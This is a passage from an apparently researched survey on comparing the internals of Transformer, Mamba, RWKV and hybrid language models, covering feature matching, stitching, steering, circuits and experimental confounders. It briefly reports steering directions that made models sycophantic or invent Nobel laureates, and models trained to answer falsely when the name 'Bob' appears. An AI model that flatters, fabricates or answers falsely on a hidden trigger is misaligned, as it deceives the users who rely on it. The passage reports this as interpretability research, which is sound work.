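Being easy to interpret doesn't prove that a feature was learned, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that autoencoders trained on Transformers with random weights often had interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Wang and colleagues' random baseline doesn't address this, because it randomised the autoencoder, not the language model. Matching Pythia's features with those of an untrained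 Mamba would be a stricter test, because even an untrained model passes on the identity of its input tokens, which could produce some matches.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) make the best case for features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but most recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. They then removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to offset the unstable features' lower activity. Removing the stable features still damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

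Together, the unstable features occupied a similar region of the hidden-state space from one run to the next, so they were not random either. This region had fewer dimensions than the region of the stable features. Each autoencoder seems to learn different axes within it. The same problem made neurons poor units to compare, but here it affects only a less important part of the space.

These results support using features as practical units, but not as a complete list of what a model represents. Before matching two architectures, researchers can train several autoencoders on each model and keep only the features that recur across them. For the rest, they can compare whole regions, for example by testing how well one model's activations in a region predict the other's. Even a stable match shows only that two features are active on the same text. To find out whether the features have the same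 effect, researchers need to change them.

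## Testing whether matched parts do the same job

Two features can be active on the same words and still have different effects. Suppose a feature in model A and a feature in model B both have an activation of 3 on "funny", 1 on "pleasant" and 0 on every other word, so their correlation is 1. Model A's output layer multiplies the activation by 2 and adds the result to the score for "positive". In model B, every later weight applied to the feature is zero. Setting the feature to zero on "funny" lowers A's score by 6 and leaves B's unchanged.

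Something similar happens in real models. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for the persecution of Falun Gong in Qwen and one for Native American history in Llama, but adding these features' directions to the hidden states did not consistently change the models' answers. They suspect that such features merely accompany others that do affect the answers.

Adding a feature's direction to the hidden states shows whether later layers can respond to it. Removing the feature, or replacing its value with the one from another input, shows whether the model used it for the original input.

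### Stitching

Stitching runs the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of another, with a learned map between them. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this as follows:

1. Choose a layer in model A and find the layer in model B whose states correlate with it most strongly.
2. Run both models on the same text and record the hidden states at those layers.
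3. Fit a linear map with a constant, h_B ≈ h_A P + b, that brings A's states as close as possible to B's.
4. Run text through A up to the chosen layer, apply the map, and let B's remaining layers predict the next token.
5. Compare the prediction loss with that of the original models.

They fitted the maps in both directions together and penalized them when mapping a state to the other model and back did not restore it. The table gives the losses, where lower is better.

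| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 medium's upper layers work almost as well on mapped states from GPT-2 small as GPT-2 small's own upper layers do. The other results are weaker than they look because the loss is logarithmic. For the Pythia pair, the loss rises from 3.14 to 3.99, so the typical probability of the correct token falls from 4.3% to 1.9%. None of the six stitched models did better than either of the models it came from.

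A good result can come from the map's flexibility. Suppose model A stores the counts of positive and negative words in a review but never compares them, while model B's upper layers need the difference. A linear map can subtract one count from the other with weights of 1 and −1, so the stitched model works even though A never computed the sentiment. Between GPT-2 small and medium, the map has about 787,000 adjustable numbers, enough for many such steps. Stitching an untrained model to B with the same kind of map would show how much the map can achieve on its own.

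Parts of two models can also be connected without training a map. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes one way to do this, using relative representations, in which each input's coordinates are its similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs. Two models can then share coordinates, but the second part must have been trained to use them, so this does not test the upper layers of an ordinary language model. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) connected GPT-2 medium to the smaller GPT-2 without training a map. On film reviews, only three of eleven runs clearly beat guessing, with about 70% accuracy.

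Stitching also tests only whether B's upper layers can use a property that A's states contain. A's own upper layers may not use it. Chen and colleagues paired only Transformers from the same family with the same tokeniser, so their results don't show whether a Transformer's upper layers could use the output of a Mamba's lower layers.

### Carrying a direction to another model

Steering means adding a direction to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. If a direction makes one model answer in French, researchers can map it into another model's hidden-state space and check whether it makes that model answer in French too.

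Chen and colleagues tried this with the two Gemma models. For each language, they subtracted the average state on English text from the average state on text in that language. They multiplied the difference by P and left out the constant b, because it cancels when one mapped state is subtracted from another:

(h₁P + b) − (h₂P + b) = (h₁ − h₂)P

None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language. For some languages, the translated directions were about as good at making the models answer in the target language as directions found in the model itself, but for others they hardly worked. Directions for more common languages tended to transfer better.

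A more specific test measures a feature's effect on one later part of the network. Chen and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small that switches off an attention head by making it attend to the marker at the start of the text. In GPT-2 medium, the translated feature did the same to a later head. But they had to search for a head that responded this way, and they could not explain why the feature also had the opposite effect in GPT-2 medium.

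Jiralerspong and Bricken carried a "sycophantic" direction from Llama to Qwen by using their crosscoder's shared features as a dictionary:

1. Find the direction in Llama with a separate method that does not involve the crosscoder.
2. Pick the ten shared features whose Llama directions are most similar to it, measured by cosine.
3. Average the Qwen directions of those ten features, with the cosines as weights.
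4. Rescale the result to the length of the original direction and add it to Qwen's hidden states.

In symbols, with wᵢ for the cosines and dᵢ for the features' directions in Qwen, the translated direction before rescaling is

v = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Both models then responded with excessive agreement and flattery. Directions for "evil" and "hallucinating" also transferred. With the "hallucinating" direction, both models invented Nobel Prize winners.

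The sycophantic direction had a cosine of at most 0.38 with any of the crosscoder's features, so it was not simply one of them, and the transfer is a real test of the shared dictionary. The translation is still rough. If the ten Llama directions were perpendicular and equally long, their weighted average would have a cosine of about 0.79 with the original direction. One of the ten features concerned narcissistic first-person language, but others concerned business letters and marketing. The evidence for all three transfers is sample replies. It would be stronger with a score on many prompts and a random mix of shared features as a control.

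### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model, using stitching instead of the crosscoder's own dictionary. They fitted a map between Llama and Qwen on separate data and used it to translate each feature's direction. They then steered the feature's own model with the original direction and the other model with the translated one, at eleven strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?"

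Claude 4.1 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, rated how alike the effects were, from 1 for completely different to 5 for nearly identical. The result is

exclusivity = 6 − likeness

A feature for floating islands made Llama describe a floating island resort, while its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The judge gave this pair a likeness of 1, so the feature's exclusivity is 5.

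The score depends heavily on the judge, Claude, which also decided beforehand which features had a clear enough steering effect to include. Its instructions were to ignore gibberish and compare only the subjects the two models moved towards. Jiralerspong and Bricken checked 25 ratings by hand. Even if they had agreed with all 25, the true error rate could still be up to about 11%.

The map is a bigger problem, because if it is poorly fitted, a feature could score as exclusive to one model even when the other model has a matching direction. The features for Chinese Communist Party alignment and American exceptionalism both scored 5, but so did Llama features for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen features for leap years and for installing software on Linux.

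Their published formula also adds a constant, b, to the translated direction, which Chen and colleagues do not. If the code also adds b, every translated feature contains the same extra component. This might explain why Qwen began repeating "the user is the user" both for floating islands and for an unrelated feature about legal problems. The judge gave the legal problems pair a likeness of 5 because the word "problem" also appeared. Repeating the ratings without b would take little work.

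The evidence is better for the two political features. Jiralerspong and Bricken steered with each of them on 30 prompts chosen for its subject, again using Claude as the judge. The American exceptionalism feature steadily raised Llama's rating for that attitude, while Qwen's stayed at the minimum. The alignment feature strongly affected Qwen and had almost no effect on Llama.

### Steering recurrent models in 2024

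An earlier study, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), tested whether interpretability methods developed for Transformers also work on recurrent models. It compared steering in Mamba-2.8B and BTLM-3B, a Transformer trained on the same text, on seven behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM, and had little effect on several behaviours in either model. The study computed steering directions separately for each model, so it did not test whether a direction from one model works in another.

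In recurrent models, researchers can intervene on the recurrent state as well as the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues added a direction to the recurrent state of RWKV, and the model wrote a story about dogs in French. Steering both the recurrent state and the residual stream had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but smaller than the sum of their separate effects. This makes sense because a change in the residual stream also alters what enters the recurrent state.

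They also trained versions of Mamba and BTLM to give false answers whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. In both models, linear probes trained on prompts with "Alice" could still recover the correct answer from the models' hidden states on "Bob" prompts.

### Copying a repeated pattern

Comparing circuits means examining how several parts of each model work together. Induction is a common test case. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace wrote" and later "Ada" again, a language model should predict "Lovelace". In a Transformer, one attention head copies information about the first "Ada" into the position of "Lovelace". At the second "Ada", another head attends to that position and raises the score for "Lovelace".

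Wang and colleagues looked for the equivalent in Mamba-130M with path patching:

1. Run the model on the clean text and record its internal values.
2. Run it on a corrupted text, for example with another surname in place of "Lovelace".
3. Run the clean text again with one component's values taken from the corrupted run. Let the change spread only along the paths under study and hold everything else at its clean values.
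4. Measure how far the score for "Lovelace" falls.

They first patched the recurrent state just before the second "Ada", one layer at a time. Layer 17 of 24 had the largest effect, layer 20 had a weaker one, and the other layers had hardly any. They then patched the input to layer 17's state at each position. Only the position after "Lovelace" ("wrote" in this example) had a substantial effect. Finally, they patched the inputs to the short convolution at "wrote" and found that the convolution combines information from "Ada" and "Lovelace".

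Mamba therefore uses a similar algorithm with different parts. The convolution joins the two neighbouring words, the recurrent state stores the pair, and the model retrieves it at the second "Ada". But Mamba writes the pair into its state one position later than a Transformer does. A researcher who patched Mamba's state input only at "Lovelace" would see almost no effect and could wrongly conclude that Mamba has no such circuit.

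Wang and colleagues don't know why the delay occurs. The convolution covers four positions, so it could already combine both words at "Lovelace". They saw the same delay in an early look at a second task. They compared the two circuits qualitatively and did not measure how similar they are.

### Similar accuracy by different routes

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) quantitatively compared seven architectures in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models to look up values, as in "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the answer is 3. They corrupted the first C, called the key, then restored the clean hidden state at a single position before the second layer. The table shows the average probability that the widest models gave to the correct answer.

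| Architecture | Clean text | Key corrupted | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the final token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

In the Transformer and in Based, which alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, the first layer moves the key to the value's position, and the second layer then retrieves the value. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer already delivers the answer to the final token. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

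Patching inside the Mamba layer showed that the short convolution moves the key there too. Only one of the trained Mamba models moved it to the value's own position, which fits the delay Wang and colleagues found. Their circuit also joins and retrieves the pair within one layer. Without the convolution, Mamba failed to learn this task. On a harder version, where keys and values need not be neighbours, Mamba without convolutions learned a two-layer solution like the Transformer's. The architecture alone therefore doesn't determine which mechanism a model learns.

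Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found that the large pre-trained models they studied share a two-step mechanism. A gather head summarises each piece of text in its last token, and an aggregate head collects the right summary. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives the example of a list with the line "scallops:50". The gather head stores the pair at the line break, and the aggregate head later finds it there and extracts the 50.

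A shortened Llama-3.1-8B with a single attention head in each of its last two layers scored 66.3% on MMLU, where the model must choose the letter of the correct answer. Removing the gather head lowered the score to 24.4%, and removing the aggregate head instead lowered it to 25.6%, both about the same as guessing. The score on tasks that don't require choosing a letter stayed at about 39%. The full model might lose less because it has later layers that could compensate.

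Bick and colleagues found the same two roles in Falcon-Mamba and in Llamba, a Mamba-2 model. Falcon-Mamba is the better evidence because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama. The state-space models spread their focus over neighbouring tokens and needed more heads to do the same job. Replacing one of these heads with attention in a pre-trained state-space model raised its MMLU score more than placing attention anywhere else.

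Bick and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues to the difference between shallow models trained on artificial tasks and large models trained on language. The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because Arora and colleagues found both steps in Mamba, within a single layer.

### Why Mamba fails to retrieve

*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) found that two large Mamba-2 models retrieved poorly from long lists even when the space in their fixed-size state should not matter. Running out of that space is the usual explanation for Mamba's weaker retrieval. In the test, the prompt first named a person, then listed a phone book, then asked for that person's number, so the model had to remember only one entry. Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy.

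Yarden and colleagues then intervened on the gates that control how much of each token enters the recurrent state. When they copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from the run with the word "target" into the run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. The reverse swap lowered accuracy to the level of the run without the word. Increasing the gates at those ten tokens made retrieval nearly perfect, though this intervention gives the model the answer's location.

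Probes showed why the gates were wrong. Without the flag, the hidden states took nearly ten layers to clearly mark the requested entry, and the gates reflected this only several layers later. Swapping the gates helped most in the early and middle layers, including some where a probe could already detect the entry's relevance but the gates did not yet respond. A comparison based on probes alone would have missed that the gates in those layers were not using this information.

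Yarden and colleagues intervened only in Mamba, and the evidence that Transformers do better on this task comes from earlier work. A Transformer has no such gate, so the nearest equivalent test would swap the attention weights that the final tokens give to the requested entry and check whether accuracy changes as much.

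## Separating the effect of architecture from the effect of training

Comparative studies often attribute a difference between two models to architecture. Spelled out, the argument usually runs as follows:

1. Both models received the same inputs.
2. The measure means the same thing in both models.
3. The models had the same training data and objective, and were equal in size and skill.
4. The difference is larger than the seed baseline, the difference between two copies of one model trained from different random seeds.
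5. Therefore, architecture caused the difference.

The inputs are the easiest part to check. They differ when two tokenisers split the text differently, and using a shared tokeniser or the alignment methods described earlier fixes this.

Even on identical text, the measure may not be comparable across models. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reads out the recurrent state and the residual stream in several Mamba models and in Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid that also uses attention. The readout misses the keys and values that attention stores, so it covers less of the hybrid's memory than of a pure Mamba's. The models also differ in size, training, tokeniser and skill, so the paper draws its main evidence from comparisons within each model. This is a sound way to avoid the problem, but it gives up the direct comparison of architectures.

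### The withdrawn feature count

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) had to withdraw a comparison between Mamba and a Transformer because it did not measure the two models equally. They trained a six-layer Mamba and a four-layer Transformer on about 21 years of daily data to predict stock returns for 50 large American companies. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the models' activations and counted the features selective for a market regime (rising, falling or sideways). The first version of the paper reported 283 such features in Mamba and 170 in the Transformer.

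The corrected version withdrew these figures because the autoencoders had very different input sizes. Its table of computing resources still lists Mamba dictionaries with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 features. Mamba has 512 channels with 16 memory values each, which makes 8,192, so the autoencoders in the first version were probably trained on Mamba's recurrent state. The Transformer's hidden state has only 256 numbers. Mamba's 283 features are 0.9% of a dictionary of 32,768. If the Transformer's dictionary had 1,024 features, as it does in the correction, its 170 features are 16.6%, and a comparison by share would have favoured the Transformer.

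In the corrected comparison, both dictionaries had 1,024 features and took 256-dimensional hidden states as input. Mamba had 115 selective features (11.2%) and the Transformer had 20 (1.95%). The ratio rose from 1.7 to almost 6, but Roy and colleagues report it only as a descriptive result.

The regime labels had leaked into the original experiment in two ways. A statistical model had produced the labels from market variables that overlapped with the network's inputs, and an extra output had trained the network to predict the labels. With both leaks, a classifier identified the regimes from Mamba's features with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. With only one leak, it scored about 0.37 to 0.40. With neither, it scored 0.398, compared with 0.435 for a simple classifier on the raw inputs and 0.364 for features from an untrained Mamba. On labels independent of the inputs, Mamba scored 0.343 and the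 Transformer 0.313, while guessing would score 0.315.

Even the corrected count is weak evidence for an effect of architecture. The two models were equal in skill only in the sense that neither could predict returns, and they differed in depth. Roy and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and they used the untrained Mamba as a baseline for the classification scores but not for the count.

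The count of 115 selective features is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, Roy and colleagues stop basing claims on selectivity counts, and they find only 67 to 69 active features in each Mamba layer. A selective feature has to be active, so the 115 must come from a different dictionary or a looser definition. At most, the result shows that more features varied with the regime in this one Mamba than in this one Transformer. The project cost about $20 in computing, so repeating it with several seeds would be affordable.

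### Models trained on the same text

Training data is the most obvious confounder. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their models shared training data within a family but not between families, and pre-training caused a similar problem in the four-model comparison of 2019. Pythia, Mamba and RWKV partly avoid this problem because developers trained versions of all three on the Pile, a collection of about 300 billion tokens. *Revenge of the Fallen?* (2024) used them for this reason to compare how well different architectures predict human language comprehension. However, their training still differed because each developer chose their own optimiser settings.

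In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained small models of the Pythia, Mamba and RWKV designs with the same tokeniser and the same six seeds. For a given seed, all three designs received the same text at the same step. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models assigned to words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether or not the models shared an architecture.

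This agreement is only in the models' outputs. Word frequency, short word sequences and similarity to the context explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities, so two models can agree closely and still compute their predictions differently. The models suit a study of internals because a researcher could compare seeds and architectures within one set. However, they were trained on only about 2 billion tokens, and Michaelov and colleagues kept each architecture's original hyperparameters where possible.

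Fu and colleagues did examine internals, in the number experiment described earlier. They gave every architecture the same text, tokeniser, batch size and learning-rate schedule. They also varied the training text while keeping the Transformer fixed, so the effects of data and architecture can be compared on one scale. The table starts from a Transformer trained with the Muon optimiser and changes one thing at a time. The score measures how well a number's last digit can be predicted from its embedding.

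| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Gated DeltaNet instead of the Transformer | 77.8 |
| Mamba-2 instead of the Transformer | 76.7 |
| AdamW instead of Muon | 72.1 |
| Context of 64 tokens instead of 1,024 | 72.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers in each text replaced with numbers from other texts | 28.8 |

Replacing the numbers lowered the score 6.5 times as much as switching to Mamba-2 did. Real training sets rarely differ that much, but even changing the optimiser had a larger effect than changing the architecture. Data can also produce similarities. The frequencies of the numbers in the training text already have the same periodic pattern as the models' embeddings.

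### Equal settings and well-tuned settings

A shared training recipe can still favour one architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, trained more than 3,000 small models, many of them on a task that requires looking up several values in a list. Transformers succeeded over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena, two alternatives to attention, scored near zero at most rates and almost perfectly at a few. An earlier comparison had tried only a few widely spaced rates, so it could miss the good ones. When Okpekpe and Orvieto searched more finely, Mamba solved the task on lists much longer than the width of its hidden state, a result considered impossible for recurrent models in the earlier work.

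Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easily they train rather than in what they can express. Their own results limit this claim, because Hyena still clearly trailed the Transformer at small widths after careful tuning. Starting weights also matter. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) made copying and recall much easier for Mamba to learn by changing only its initialisation.

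"The same training" can mean identical settings or settings tuned equally well for each model. Identical settings show what happens when a developer swaps one architecture into an existing recipe. Separate tuning shows what each architecture can learn under good conditions. It is better for studying internals, because the hidden states of a failed run reveal little about an architecture. In their lookup experiments, Arora and colleagues trained seven architectures on the same examples, searched learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.03 for each one, and then tested the mechanisms by intervention. Their experiments still leave a structural difference, since only Mamba lacks feed-forward layers, and the tasks are artificial.

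Language models with different architectures are hard to match in both size and prediction skill. In the 2018 comparison by Peters and colleagues, the best language model was also by far the largest. If one architecture learns faster, two models of equal size and training will differ in skill. Stopping the faster one early can equalise their skill, but then their training is unequal. A researcher can report one comparison at equal training and another at equal prediction loss. Michaelov and colleagues saved 73 checkpoints of each model, so their models can be compared at equal loss.

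### Repeated training runs

The random seed can determine whether a model learns a task. Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers to add numbers that were each a single token. With AdamW, the model trained from one seed learned a general solution, but the model trained from the other never did. Mechanisms can also vary within an architecture. In the experiment by Arora and colleagues, the Mamba model of width 32 retrieved the answer in its second layer, while Mamba models of other widths retrieved it in their first.

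Several sets of repeated training runs are available. The developers of Pythia released nine extra runs, each with a different seed, for every model size up to 410 million parameters. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) uses nine runs of the smallest model, with 154 checkpoints each, to check whether attention heads that help with ambiguous words appear at similar points in training and in similar places in the model. For BERT, *The MultiBERTs* (2021) provides models pre-trained from different seeds, 25 of which Klabunde and colleagues used in their benchmark. The release also includes a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for chance variation from the pre-training seed, the fine-tuning seed and the limited number of test examples.

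Repeating only one of the architectures is not enough, because the other may vary more. A simple test shows how many runs are necessary. Suppose there are n runs of each architecture and a distance between every pair of runs. If architecture made no difference, the true division into two groups would separate the runs no better than any other division into equal halves. The number of such divisions is

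(2n)! / (2 · n! · n!)

With two runs of each architecture, there are only 3 ways to split the four models into two equal groups, so the split by architecture would come out best by chance a third of the time. Three runs of each give 10 possible splits, and four give 35, which lowers the chance to 2.9%. With six runs of each, as in the models of Michaelov and colleagues, there are 462 possible splits and the chance is 0.2%.

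Ben-Artzy and Schwartz checked their geometric measures with five random seeds, but the seeds changed only the sample of text, not the two trained models. The measures varied by about 0.5% or less on average, so the choice of text hardly mattered. A separately trained Pythia or Mamba could still differ by more. Wang and colleagues did include a second Pythia. They found a weaker match between Pythia and RWKV than between Pythia and Mamba, but didn't conclude that RWKV is less similar to Pythia, since the training of the autoencoders could be responsible.

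### Untrained networks

An untrained network shows what its architecture produces without learning. Wu and colleagues used CKA to compare randomly initialised versions of GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that models were more similar within a family than across families. They conclude that something intrinsic to a family makes its members similar, regardless of training. The tokeniser may contribute, because it splits text the same way for all members of a family, even before training.

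The lower layers of trained models also resembled many layers of the random ones. Some similarity between trained models may therefore come from the input words passing through the network with little processing.

Hoang and colleagues reset the weights in three standard ways to create the untrained models for their rank measurements. The table gives the effective rank at the output.

| Weights | GPT-Neo-1.3B (Transformer) | Mamba-1.4B | RWKV-7-1.5B |
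|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.320 | 0.203 | 0.318 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.215 | 0.625 | 0.606 |
| Random, Xavier | 0.088 | 0.556 | 0.586 |
| Random, Kaiming | 0.101 | 0.676 | 0.353 |

Mamba has a lower rank than GPT-Neo after training but a much higher rank before training, which matches the family averages reported earlier. Rank also depends on initialisation, ranging from 0.353 to 0.606 for untrained RWKV models.

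Untrained baselines can mislead when a measure depends on a second trained component, such as a probe. *SAEBench* (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for a trained and a random Pythia-1B. The trained model did better on most measures, but the random one did better on a test that removes features and records the effect on probes. Probes on the random model were much less accurate even before any features were removed, so the two scores may not be comparable. Heap and colleagues are still right to recommend random baselines as a routine check, because a result that also appears without training can't be evidence of learning. But a difference that appears only after training may still come from architecture, if the design affects what the model learns.

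### Hybrids and exchanged parts

A hybrid model's attention and Mamba layers train together on the same data with the same optimiser. The change in geometry after each of Jamba2's attention layers therefore can't come from a difference in training data. But attention layers in a hybrid may specialise in whatever the Mamba layers do badly, which would make them behave differently from those in a pure Transformer. Their positions are also fixed, so the effect of layer type can be confused with the effect of depth. Training several hybrids with attention layers in different places would separate these two effects.

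Even a perfectly controlled comparison doesn't show which part of the architecture causes a difference. When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the LSTM that had failed on numbers, its scores rose from near zero to 85 for telling odd numbers from even ones and to 39 for the last digit. Much of its failure therefore came from lacking residual connections, which are independent of recurrence. The LSTM also had only 101 million parameters outside the embeddings, compared with 185 to 189 million in the other models, and this may explain some of the remaining gap.

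Okpekpe and Orvieto found something similar for attention. A one-layer Transformer couldn't do their lookup task, while a well-tuned one-layer Mamba could. The Transformer succeeded once they added a short convolution. They also report that Mamba can do the task without its own convolution, whereas Arora and colleagues found that Mamba failed to learn simple lookup without it. The two groups used different versions of the task, one with several questions per list and the other with a single question, and each ran its own search for learning rates. Repeating each group's experiment with the other's task and settings would show whether Mamba needs the convolution or only learns more easily with it.
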